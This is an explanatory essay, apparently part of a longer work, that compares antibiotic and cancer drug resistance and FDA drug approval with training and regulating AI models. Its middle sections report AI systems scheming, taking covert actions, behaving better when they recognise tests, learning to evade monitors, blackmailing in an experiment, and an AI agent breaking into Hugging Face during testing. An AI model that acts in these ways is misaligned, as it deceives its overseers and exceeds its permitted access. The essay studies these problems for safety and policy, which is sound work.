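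Doctors first saw the benefit in tuberculosis. According to Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017), in *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*, the resistant share of the bacteria in a patient taking streptomycin alone could rise from 1 in 88,750 to 1 in 367 within five weeks. The Medical Research Council therefore ran a second trial, which added a synthetic drug called PAS:

| Treatment | Cases with streptomycin-resistant bacteria |
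|---|---|
| Streptomycin alone | 70% after 120 days |
| Streptomycin and PAS | At most 9% |
| Streptomycin every three days, and PAS | 0% |

The dose of the second drug also mattered. In a third trial, 5 grams of PAS a day was enough to treat the disease, but 41% of patients on this dose developed streptomycin resistance within five months, compared with 7% of those on 20 grams. Researchers who measured only recovery might have chosen the lower dose.

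Two drugs were still not quite enough for the worst infections. Roughly one tuberculosis bacterium in 10⁵ resists streptomycin, and a severe case may involve 10¹⁰ bacteria. If resistance to each drug is equally common, about one bacterium in such a patient resists two drugs. The expected number that resist three is 10⁻⁵. When doctors added a third drug, isoniazid, and continued treatment for one to two years, relapse rates fell as low as 4%. The standard treatment now uses four drugs over six months.

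HIV mutates even faster, because the enzyme that copies its genes often makes errors and does not correct them. When patients took the first approved drug, zidovudine, on its own, the virus often became resistant within months. Doctors began combining three drugs in the mid-1990s, and the death rate from HIV in the United States fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. Patients have to keep taking the drugs because some of the virus lies dormant in their cells, where the drugs cannot reach it.

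### The current toll

Drug-resistant bacterial infections contributed to an estimated 4.71 million deaths in 2021, according to figures quoted in *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections*. Of these, 1.14 million were attributable to resistance itself, meaning they would probably not have happened if the bacteria had been susceptible to the drugs. *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of about 39 million deaths between now and 2050.

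In 2023, the latest year with global WHO figures, about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant to antibiotics, according to the WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025), which draws on more than 23 million confirmed cases. CIDRAP's *WHO: Antimicrobial resistance is widespread globally and increasing* reports that between 2018 and 2023 resistance rose in over 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that the WHO monitors, by an average of 5% to 15% a year. Laboratories tend to test the sickest patients, so one in six probably overstates the risk of resistance in an ordinary infection.

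Resistance can also decline. According to Libnanews' *Antibioresistance* (2026), bloodstream infections in the European Union with MRSA, a resistant staphylococcus that spreads in hospitals, fell by 19% between 2019 and 2025, although they have risen again in the past two years. Over the same period, bloodstream infections with *Klebsiella* bacteria that resist carbapenems, a group of powerful antibiotics, rose by 72%.

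### Holding a tumour in check

Tumours become resistant in much the same way, except that the variants are the patient's own cells. The cells mutate as they divide, a drug kills the sensitive ones, and the resistant ones pass their mutations on. Some lung cancers depend on a faulty version of a gene called *ALK*, and companies have produced several generations of drugs that block it. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* explains that these tumours tend to become resistant to one drug and then to the next, as bacteria do when doctors give antibiotics one after another.

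Oncologists often give the highest dose a patient can tolerate until the cancer grows again. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) argues that this can be a mistake when the cancer can't be cured. Resistant cells usually use extra energy, for example to run the pumps that expel the drug, so without the drug they grow more slowly than sensitive cells. A heavy dose kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with no competition for space and nutrients.

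Adaptive therapy tries to use this competition. The doctor stops the drug once the tumour has shrunk, lets the sensitive cells grow back and crowd out the resistant ones, and then starts the drug again. The goal is to control the tumour for as long as possible instead of eradicating it.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with abiraterone, a hormone drug, in 17 men with advanced prostate cancer. They measured the tumour by PSA, a protein in the blood. They stopped the drug when a man's PSA had fallen by more than half and resumed it when his PSA returned to its starting level. The cancer progressed after a median of 33.5 months, compared with 14.3 months for 16 men who took the drug continuously. Median survival was 58.5 months, compared with 31.3. The men on adaptive therapy spent 46% of their time off the drug.

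These are large differences, but the trial was not randomized. The 16 men in the comparison group had chosen standard treatment, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affect survival. Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticised an earlier report on the first 11 patients for omitting factors known to predict how well men do on abiraterone. He also objected to its comparison with 546 men in another trial, because only the adaptive group had to respond to the drug before joining. The 2022 report is better on both points. Everyone in its comparison group had responded to the drug, and the groups had similar PSA levels and tumour grades at the start.

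Earlier trials of intermittent hormone treatment found little or no difference in outcomes, according to *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer*. Zhang and colleagues blame the design of those trials. In one, patients took the drug continuously for the first eight months, which in the researchers' simulations killed nearly all the sensitive cells that adaptive therapy needs. Their explanation is plausible, but they already knew the result when they proposed it. A better test is ANZUP's *ANZadapt*, a randomized trial in Australia and New Zealand that aimed to enrol 84 patients and is now in follow-up. Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy* describes another trial, in ovarian cancer.

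### Which conditions hold in training?

All three conditions loosely hold when a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning. The variants are behaviours instead of organisms, and a bad behaviour is resistant if the grader cannot tell it from a good one.

| Condition | Bacteria and tumours | A model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Cells carry different mutations | The model's attempts at a task differ |
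| Selection | The drug kills sensitive cells | The grader rewards some attempts more than others |
| Inheritance | Survivors pass on their genes | Changes to the weights last, and carry over to models trained from the same checkpoint |

Training selects quite differently from an antibiotic, however, because it leaves honest answers as well as hidden deception, while an antibiotic leaves only resistant bacteria to repopulate the body. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 attempts, 900 are honest, 90 are openly deceptive and 10 are deceptive in a way the grader misses. If training eliminated the open deception and changed nothing else, the share of hidden deception would rise only from 1.0% to 1.1%, or 10 of the remaining 910 attempts.

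Hidden deception would become common only if it scored better than honesty. This could happen on tasks that are too hard for the model, if the grader gives more credit for a convincing fake than for an admission of failure. But even if hidden deception never spread, the developer couldn't measure it. The grader would miss all the deception that remained, so the measured rate would be zero, an instance of Goodhart's law.

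### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to remove a fault of this kind. The fault was scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other goal. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. As a surrogate for scheming, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to a task.

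The researchers trained versions of two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse a task and say why if it cannot comply. The researchers hoped that teaching principles would avoid a model that behaved well only where it expected scrutiny. Other researchers independently built more than 180 test situations unlike those in the training. OpenAI also tested separately for deception in realistic chats, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code.

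| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in chat conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions became about thirty times rarer, but deception in chat fell only by about half. OpenAI warns against comparing the two directly, because it measured them differently, and says it does not fully understand why deception in chat fell less.

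One possible reason is the models' awareness of being tested, which increased after the training. To find out whether it affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being in a test made covert actions more common, and adding such remarks made them less common. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved only after researchers suppressed its signals for "fake", which also suggests that awareness of being tested affects behaviour.

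A treatment that has done nothing can look effective if the model gets better at recognising tests. For example, a model might act covertly in 20% of the situations it believes are real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 12.4%. If it later recognises 95% of them, they will measure about 2%, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

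OpenAI accepts that awareness of being tested could explain part of the fall in covert actions. But it also saw this awareness rise after ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities, which was unrelated to scheming. This makes it less likely that the rise is resistance in the medical sense, since a drug cannot select for resistance in patients who never took it. Models may become better at recognising tests as they become more capable. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give one copy of a checkpoint the anti-scheming training and another the same amount of neutral training, then compare how often each recognises a test.

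The study therefore shows that the training reduced covert actions in tests, but not how much it reduced them in real use. OpenAI points out that a model that has learned to hide its scheming better looks the same from the outside as one that has stopped scheming. Other researchers have found that models trained under a monitor sometimes learn to evade it and keep misbehaving. OpenAI says it has no evidence that models now in use could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming.

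### Keeping some tests in reserve

Doctors can slow resistance by using antibiotics sparingly, known as antibiotic stewardship. They avoid prescribing them for viral infections, which antibiotics do not treat, and hold some drugs back. allAfrica's *Patients Running Out of Options As Antibiotics Stop Working Against Common Infections* (2026) describes carbapenems as drugs that doctors normally keep for the most serious cases. Developers can similarly keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the trained model.

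Like an antibiotic, a held-out test can lose its value through use. If the test reveals a fault and the developer retrains the model until it passes, the test has in effect become part of the training. A developer therefore needs several such tests and has to retire each one after acting on its results. For a similar reason, OpenAI recommends that developers avoid training practices that would make a model's written reasoning a less reliable sign of what it intends.

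Antibiotic stewardship is difficult because a prescription may help one patient now, while the resistance it encourages harms other people later. The European Union aims to cut antibiotic use by 20% between 2019 and 2030, but by 2025 it had cut use by only 5%. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 63% of countries have guidelines on appropriate antibiotic use, but only 22% have both funded and fully implemented their plans against resistance. AI developers have a better incentive to keep private tests out of training, because a company that does so gets the benefit itself. Public benchmarks are more like antibiotics, since any developer can train on them, even by accident. Some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified had already appeared in models' training data.

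A reserve drug may fail the first time a doctor uses it if the bacteria are already resistant to a similar drug. Evaluation awareness could spoil a new test in the same way. The situations in the covert-action tests were not in the training data, but the models may have recognised them as artificial. Holding tests back protects against a model that has adapted to particular questions, but much less against one that can recognise tests in general. Adding more tests of the same kind would be like adding a second drug that the same mutation defeats. Interpretability methods may fail for different reasons, so they complement behavioural tests better than more tests of the same kind would.

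### Where training differs from evolution

Mutations in bacteria are mostly random, in that they occur whether or not they would help. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights, moves them towards a better score, so helpful changes don't have to arise by chance. Combination therapy works mainly because a bacterium is very unlikely to have, by chance, mutations that resist both drugs. That reason doesn't carry over to training a model against two monitors at once, because the same adjustments can make the model better at evading both.

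Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because it can directly reward a form of deception only if the model has tried it. Developers can therefore ask the question that Luria and Delbrück asked, and answer it more directly, by going back to a checkpoint from before the training and seeing whether the model already deceived people in the same way. They would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in 10,000.

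Nothing reproduces during training, either. The developer changes a single network, which contains no population of rival networks. Adaptive therapy relies on drug-sensitive cells to hold back resistant ones, so it has no clear counterpart in training. A fault also cannot spread between companies' models as a germ does, although a developer that trains a new model on an old one's answers may pass a fault on.

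Developers can also restore an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that had made its model flatter users, whereas doctors cannot bring back the less resistant bacteria of 1940. But developers have to notice the fault first, and they are least likely to do so when the fault is concealment. If they repeat the same training after restoring the checkpoint, the fault may return.

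So far the model has been the patient, but resistance in the biological sense is easier to find when the model is the drug, because the people who attack its safeguards do form a population. They try many jailbreaks, keep the ones that work and share them with others, who copy and alter them. Each new safeguard blocks some jailbreaks and leaves the rest to spread. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would not help, since people would still know the jailbreaks that work on it.

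## Should powerful models be approved like drugs before release?

Withdrawing a model does not undo the harm people have already done with it. A government could try to prevent such harm by keeping a model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe enough, as the FDA does with medicines. Under this system, called approval regulation, a company may sell a product only after required experiments and with a government licence. Applying it to AI means treating the model as the drug and the public as the patients.

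### Two disasters

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the US government inspect medicines already on sale and remove those that were adulterated or mislabelled. Companies did not have to test a medicine before selling it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a liquid called Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is sweet but poisonous. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether the mixture was toxic. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that they contained alcohol, which they did not.

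In 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies were born with missing or malformed limbs or other damage. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received the application to sell it in the United States in September 1960. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60-day review period. She had not approved the drug when the German company withdrew it in November 1961. The American company had meanwhile given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, supposedly for research, and some American babies were harmed too.

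In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug works, as well as that it is safe, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the FDA's Frances Kelsey had kept it off the US market using the 1938 law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and dubious medicines since 1959, and public alarm over thalidomide gave his bill the support it had lacked. An AI law written after an accident could likewise address something other than the accident's cause.

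### From animal tests to a label

A company first tests a drug in cells and animals, mainly to find out which doses are toxic. It then asks the FDA for permission to test the drug in people, usually in three phases:

| Stage | Typical participants | Main question | Average duration | Share of drugs that advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 people, often healthy | What dose can people tolerate? | 2.3 years | 52% |
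| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Are there signs of benefit, and at what dose? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 patients | Does it beat a placebo or the usual treatment? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| FDA review | None | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | 91% |

The durations and success rates come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group that tracked drugs from 2011 to 2020. By these figures, a drug entering phase 1 has about an 8% chance of approval (0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91), and drugs that succeed take about ten and a half years.

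The FDA approves a drug together with its label, which states the disease, the patients, the dose and the known risks. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company may not advertise those uses. The agency can later change the label or withdraw the drug.

The FDA has traditionally wanted two convincing studies before approving a drug. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that one would be the default, according to KFF Health News' *Trump's FDA To Require Only One Study For Drug Approvals, Not Two* (2026). By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials. The change should bring good drugs to patients sooner, but also let more useless ones through.

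### The cost of each mistake

Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the harm from approving a bad product is easier to see than the harm from holding back a good one. Journalists can interview people injured by an approved drug, but a patient who dies for lack of an unapproved drug may never have heard of it.

In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that Britain, which had lighter rules, had received more new drugs than the United States since 1962, and usually sooner. People called this the drug lag. British doctors were using the heart drug propranolol for angina years before the FDA approved it for that use. But Britain also got practolol, a related drug that the FDA never approved. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975 because it had damaged some patients' eyes, in the worst cases blinding them. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies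 fees to pay for more reviewers, and reviews became much faster.

A simple calculation shows how sure a regulator should be. Let p be the probability that a product is safe, G the gain from approving it if it is, and L the loss from approving it if it is not. If refusing it gains and loses nothing, approval is worthwhile on average when:

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

If approving an unsafe product does 99 times as much harm as approving a safe one does good, the regulator should approve a product only when the chance that it is safe exceeds 99%. If the harm is only nine times the good, the threshold falls to 90%.

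Suppose 90% of models of some kind are safe, and a test passes every safe model but misses 20% of the dangerous ones. Of 1,000 models, 900 safe and 20 dangerous ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 97.8% chance of being safe, which is below the 99% threshold. A second test with the same miss rate would raise the chance to 99.6%, but only if its misses were independent of the first test's.

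The regulator can also wait for more evidence. Approving the model after one test would lose about 1.2G on average. If a perfect further test delayed the model long enough to lose a tenth of the gain, waiting for it would be worth about 0.88G. The longer the delay, the less waiting is worth, as critics of the drug lag argued.

### What an approval system needs

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether drug regulation would suit frontier models. They stress that drug regulation combines compulsory testing with a veto, and that each strengthens the other. Companies follow the FDA's testing rules because they need its approval, and the FDA can make an informed decision because it set those rules. A company also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency, since it will need approval for its next drug. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required some developers to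 report test results but did not make release depend on them.

Drug regulation also relies on conditions that took decades to develop:

| What the regulator needs | How drug regulation gets it |
|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | The FDA can identify the molecule |
| Known companies | Drugs are expensive to develop, and companies need patents and approval to profit from them |
| Ways to measure the risks | Researchers know many likely harms, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur |
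| Knowledge of which tests took place | Companies register drugs before human trials, and outside hospitals and scientists take part |
| Ways to spot unapproved products | Doctors and insurers deal mostly in approved ones |

Frontier models meet these conditions poorly, first because the product is hard to define. Developers fine-tune models after release, and customers add their own tools and instructions, any of which can change the risks. The regulator could not keep up if every change needed a new approval, but if no change did, the approval would soon apply to a model that nobody was using. Carpenter and Ezell add that reports from thousands of patients taking the same molecule can be pooled, whereas reports about differently modified models may not be comparable.

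The companies are easier to identify because only a few can afford to train a frontier model. But cheaper training could bring in many small developers with little capacity for testing and paperwork. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may not have enough information to test it properly.

Measuring the risks is probably the hardest part. Regulators may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, and there may be other dangers nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A regulator who could not measure the risks would know neither p nor L in the calculation above. If the loss could be anywhere from 99 to 9,999 times the gain, the required chance of safety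 would range from 99% to 99.99%. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest rule whenever someone can imagine the end of the world.

Tests are of limited use unless the regulator can check that companies carry them out. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Even drug companies do not always complete the studies they promise. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to further study.

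A failed drug sits on a shelf, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs or data centres should also need approval. A government could detect the largest runs from the computing power they use, but it would have less control over developers abroad.

### What could be tried first

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI models. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, while statisticians and pharmacologists were inventing its methods. Governments could begin with lighter requirements, such as registering models and reporting tests and accidents, and learn from them which risks they can measure. Countries could also try different rules. Competition between them need not weaken regulation, since Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States and gradually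 tightened them.

An acknowledged weakness of this gradual approach is that the worst accidents may be impossible to recover from. Congress could respond to the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster within a year because the harm, though terrible, was limited.

The lack of good tests is also partly a reason to regulate, because regulation can make companies produce the missing knowledge. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that the drug industry was largely opaque before the FDA made companies invest in research and document it. The FDA publishes much of this material in a new form, along with its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the companies' analyses. AI developers have little incentive to disclose as much voluntarily.

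AI Now also argues that regulators should ask for evidence of benefits, since they cannot judge whether a risk is worth taking without it. Such evidence is difficult to produce for a general-purpose model, because its developer rarely makes a claim specific enough to test. A drug company says that its product lowers blood pressure in adults by a certain amount, but a model sold as a helpful assistant has no label stating a comparable claim.

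### Washington in 2026

Around the start of May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, publicly compared the government's plans for frontier models with the FDA. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) shows that the draft order had little in common with drug approval. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to a model for 90 days before launch, and the draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. President Trump still postponed the signing on 21 May, the day it was planned, saying the order could have been a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

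He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers may give the government access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order again rules out compulsory licensing.

The National Security Agency has a leading role in deciding which models are covered by the order, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes independent assessments by federally funded research centres, which do not rely on developers for money. The government would still make the final decision, and would publish criteria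 for choosing trusted partners, which the order lacks. Keeping the test secret helps stop developers from training on it, and independent assessors with security clearance could check it without making it public.

Ten days after the order, the government intervened against a model already on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that an export control directive barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company, from accessing Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, but said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

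CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his team had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic had argued that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would stop all frontier developers from releasing new ones. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable. Banning every model that can be jailbroken would be like banning every drug with a side effect, since no developer has made a model immune to jailbreaks.

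The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and then in effect vetoed the model. It had both powers that Carpenter and Ezell describe, but there was no public standard for when test results would lead to a veto. A developer could not know in advance how serious a jailbreak had to be to lead to one, or what evidence would decide the question.

In July PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported that Sriram Krishnan, the departing White House AI adviser, had again ruled out formal licensing. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during OpenAI's internal test of an unreleased model. Approval before release would have come too late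 to prevent it.

Leaders of AI companies have proposed other models of regulation. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body, and Amodei suggested an agency like those that oversee aviation. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning AI researcher, prefers the comparison with drugs. Financial Express quotes him as saying that a drug company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that a similar requirement is "the very least we should have for AI".

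### The case against approval

Opponents' most direct objection is that approval would be slow. Ten years of trials would be absurd for a model that its developer will replace within a year. A review could be much shorter, but it would reveal less. Experts can find out in 30 days whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but not whether a year of conversations with it leaves lonely people better or worse off.

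Trump worries about what China will do while American developers wait for approval. Drug regulation only partly answers this worry. A foreign company must satisfy the FDA to sell medicine in the United States, and a licence for AI could apply to foreign models in the same way. But such a licence would not stop another government from using an unlicensed model for espionage or war.

Approval could also protect the largest companies from competition, since few others could afford the billion dollars that Hinton mentions. A law could exempt small developers, but the exemption would become dangerous if they learned to build powerful models cheaply.

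Some critics, including several libertarian writers whom Carpenter and Ezell cite, would rather rely on lawsuits or a legal duty of care instead of approval. Both can exist alongside approval, as they do in medicine. They also work poorly for the worst harms, because a company cannot pay more in compensation than it owns.

The strongest objection is that nobody has a reliable test for whether a frontier model is safe in general, so an approval might reassure the public without protecting it. This objection is weaker against a review limited to specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where experts at least know what to look for.

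### Where the proposals stand

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to act on AI and gives their majorities as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both majorities fall short of the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

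The American AI Security Act comes closest to drug approval. As MeriTalk describes it, developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA before release and after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally release a model only if they followed its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. American drug law had a similar default from 1938 until Congress abolished it in 1962.

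Most other proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model without requiring approval for the rest:

| Proposal | Main power over models | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory NSA review before release | Introduced 10 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permits for advanced development, and a ban on superintelligence | Introduced in September |
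| National AI Charter Act | Licences for companies, and approval of high-risk systems | Framework only |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders after certain incidents | Introduced in July |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety rules and emergency power to stop a model | Outline, 19 November |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court order to halt a model | Privately circulated |

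The bill on superintelligence is the harshest, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. The outline of the SAFE AI Act is bipartisan and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A Senate draft that Stan described in September (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026) would instead override state AI laws and let Washington block models.

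Anthropic's draft bill differs from drug approval mainly in who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product is safe, but under the draft the government would have to show that a model is dangerous. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The department would often depend on the developer and its outside evaluators for the evidence.

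The AI Kill Switch Act shows that a law can fail to cover the accident that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model and began during a test. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the act covers systems offered to customers, and incidents outside structured testing.

### Licensing the practitioner

Nobody can list in advance everything people will ask of a general-purpose model, and in this respect it is more like a doctor than a drug. Governments license doctors based on examinations and supervised work rather than clinical trials, and can revoke their licences.

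*Alignment Plausibility* draws on this system for health AI. Williams and colleagues propose that regulators assess a product for a defined health use in a defined group of people, with defined safeguards, rather than give a model a practitioner's licence. Their example is TheraGPT, a fictional therapy chatbot. Its developer would have to specify values drawn from clinical practice, such as not giving reassurance that helps a patient avoid a problem. The developer would then have to show that training instils these values and that oversight can detect slow harms such as growing dependence.

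Williams and colleagues distinguish three ways a developer can argue that a system is safe: the system is incapable of harm, outside controls prevent harm, or the system can be trusted even though it could do harm. A therapy chatbot is clearly capable of harm, and a filter that checks single messages will miss damage that builds up over weeks. They conclude that its developer must argue that the chatbot can be trusted, which they admit is the argument the field is currently least equipped to make.

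Approving a model for a narrow use would ease two of the difficulties with general-purpose models, because the product would be defined and the developer would have to claim a specific benefit. But a plausible account of the benefit is not enough, since doctors had one for giving oestrogen to prevent heart disease. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence before and after release but leave the choice of measures largely to the developer, who could pick a surrogate that makes the product look good. A regulator could instead require a randomized trial that measures, for example, whether patients are less depressed after six months.

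Such a scheme would also have to deal with general-purpose chatbots that people use as therapists anyway. Williams and colleagues report that Australia's medicines regulator says these may count as medical devices. Their developers must either prevent people from seeking health support through them or show that the chatbots are safe for that use.

Licensing the model itself as a practitioner would work less well. A developer can alter a model overnight, whereas a doctor's habits usually change slowly. Every copy of a model also has the same faults, while one doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients. Finally, the threat of losing a licence influences doctors because they have careers to protect, and with AI, the company is the closest to having a similar stake.

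Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal, modelled on the supervision of national banks, to license AI companies. Each company would need a federal charter and would have to renew it every ten years. Its executives would certify its safety and compliance each quarter, under penalty of perjury. The charter would still apply when the company modified a model, so the government would not have to decide whether each change had created a new product. But executives can certify only what they know, and an honest company can still release a model with an undetected fault. Jayapal's framework therefore keeps a separate approval for high-risk systems, which would still require a way to test them.

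## What is learned only after release?

A drug can pass every test the FDA requires and still turn out, years later, to harm some of the people who take it. Trials are usually too small and too short to reveal uncommon harms. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge, a medical news service.

### The rule of three

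Suppose that n patients take a drug in a trial and none of them has a certain reaction. If each patient has the same probability p of having it, the probability that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the value of p at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, and treat it as an upper limit on the risk:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After 3,000 patients without a case, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then took the drug, 10,000 of them could have the reaction. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients, far more than most drugs are tested on before approval.

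Even this limit is optimistic, because it covers only reactions that appear before the trial ends, in patients like those who took part. It also assumes that doctors would recognise a single case as a reaction to the drug, which is unlikely with something as common as a heart attack. If a drug raised the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.2%, a one-year trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

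### From a suspicion to a warning

Pharmacovigilance is the detection and assessment of a drug's harms after it is on sale. Much of it starts with spontaneous reports. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, in response to thalidomide. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report any reaction they suspect a drug caused, without having to prove the connection. The FDA also keeps a database of such reports. American doctors report voluntarily, but a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must tell the agency within 15 days.

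Analysts then search the reports for signals, which are patterns that might indicate a new harm. In disproportionality analysis, they compare how often reports on one drug name a particular event with how often reports on all other drugs do. For example:

| | Reports that name the event | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| All other drugs | 100 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

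Dividing 5% by 0.5% gives a ratio of 10. If the drug had followed the general pattern, only 2 of its 400 reports would have named the event, rather than 20, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

A ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes the event ten times as likely. The reports do not record how many people took the drug, and 20 cases would be alarming among 2,000 users but perhaps trivial among 2 million. Most reactions also go unreported, typically 94% of them according to Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies. News coverage can prompt a burst of reports about one drug even when its risk has not changed.

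The ratio can even change for reasons unrelated to the event. If the drug also caused a harmless rash, and doctors sent in 3,600 reports of it, then 20 of 4,000 reports would be about the serious event. The ratio would fall from 10 to 1, though the drug would be just as dangerous.

A signal is therefore a reason to do a follow-up study. This is often a cohort study of medical records, which show how many people took the drug and how many of them had the event. Confounding can still mislead the researchers. If the harm seems real, the regulator can change the label, restrict who may take the drug or have it withdrawn.

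### Vioxx

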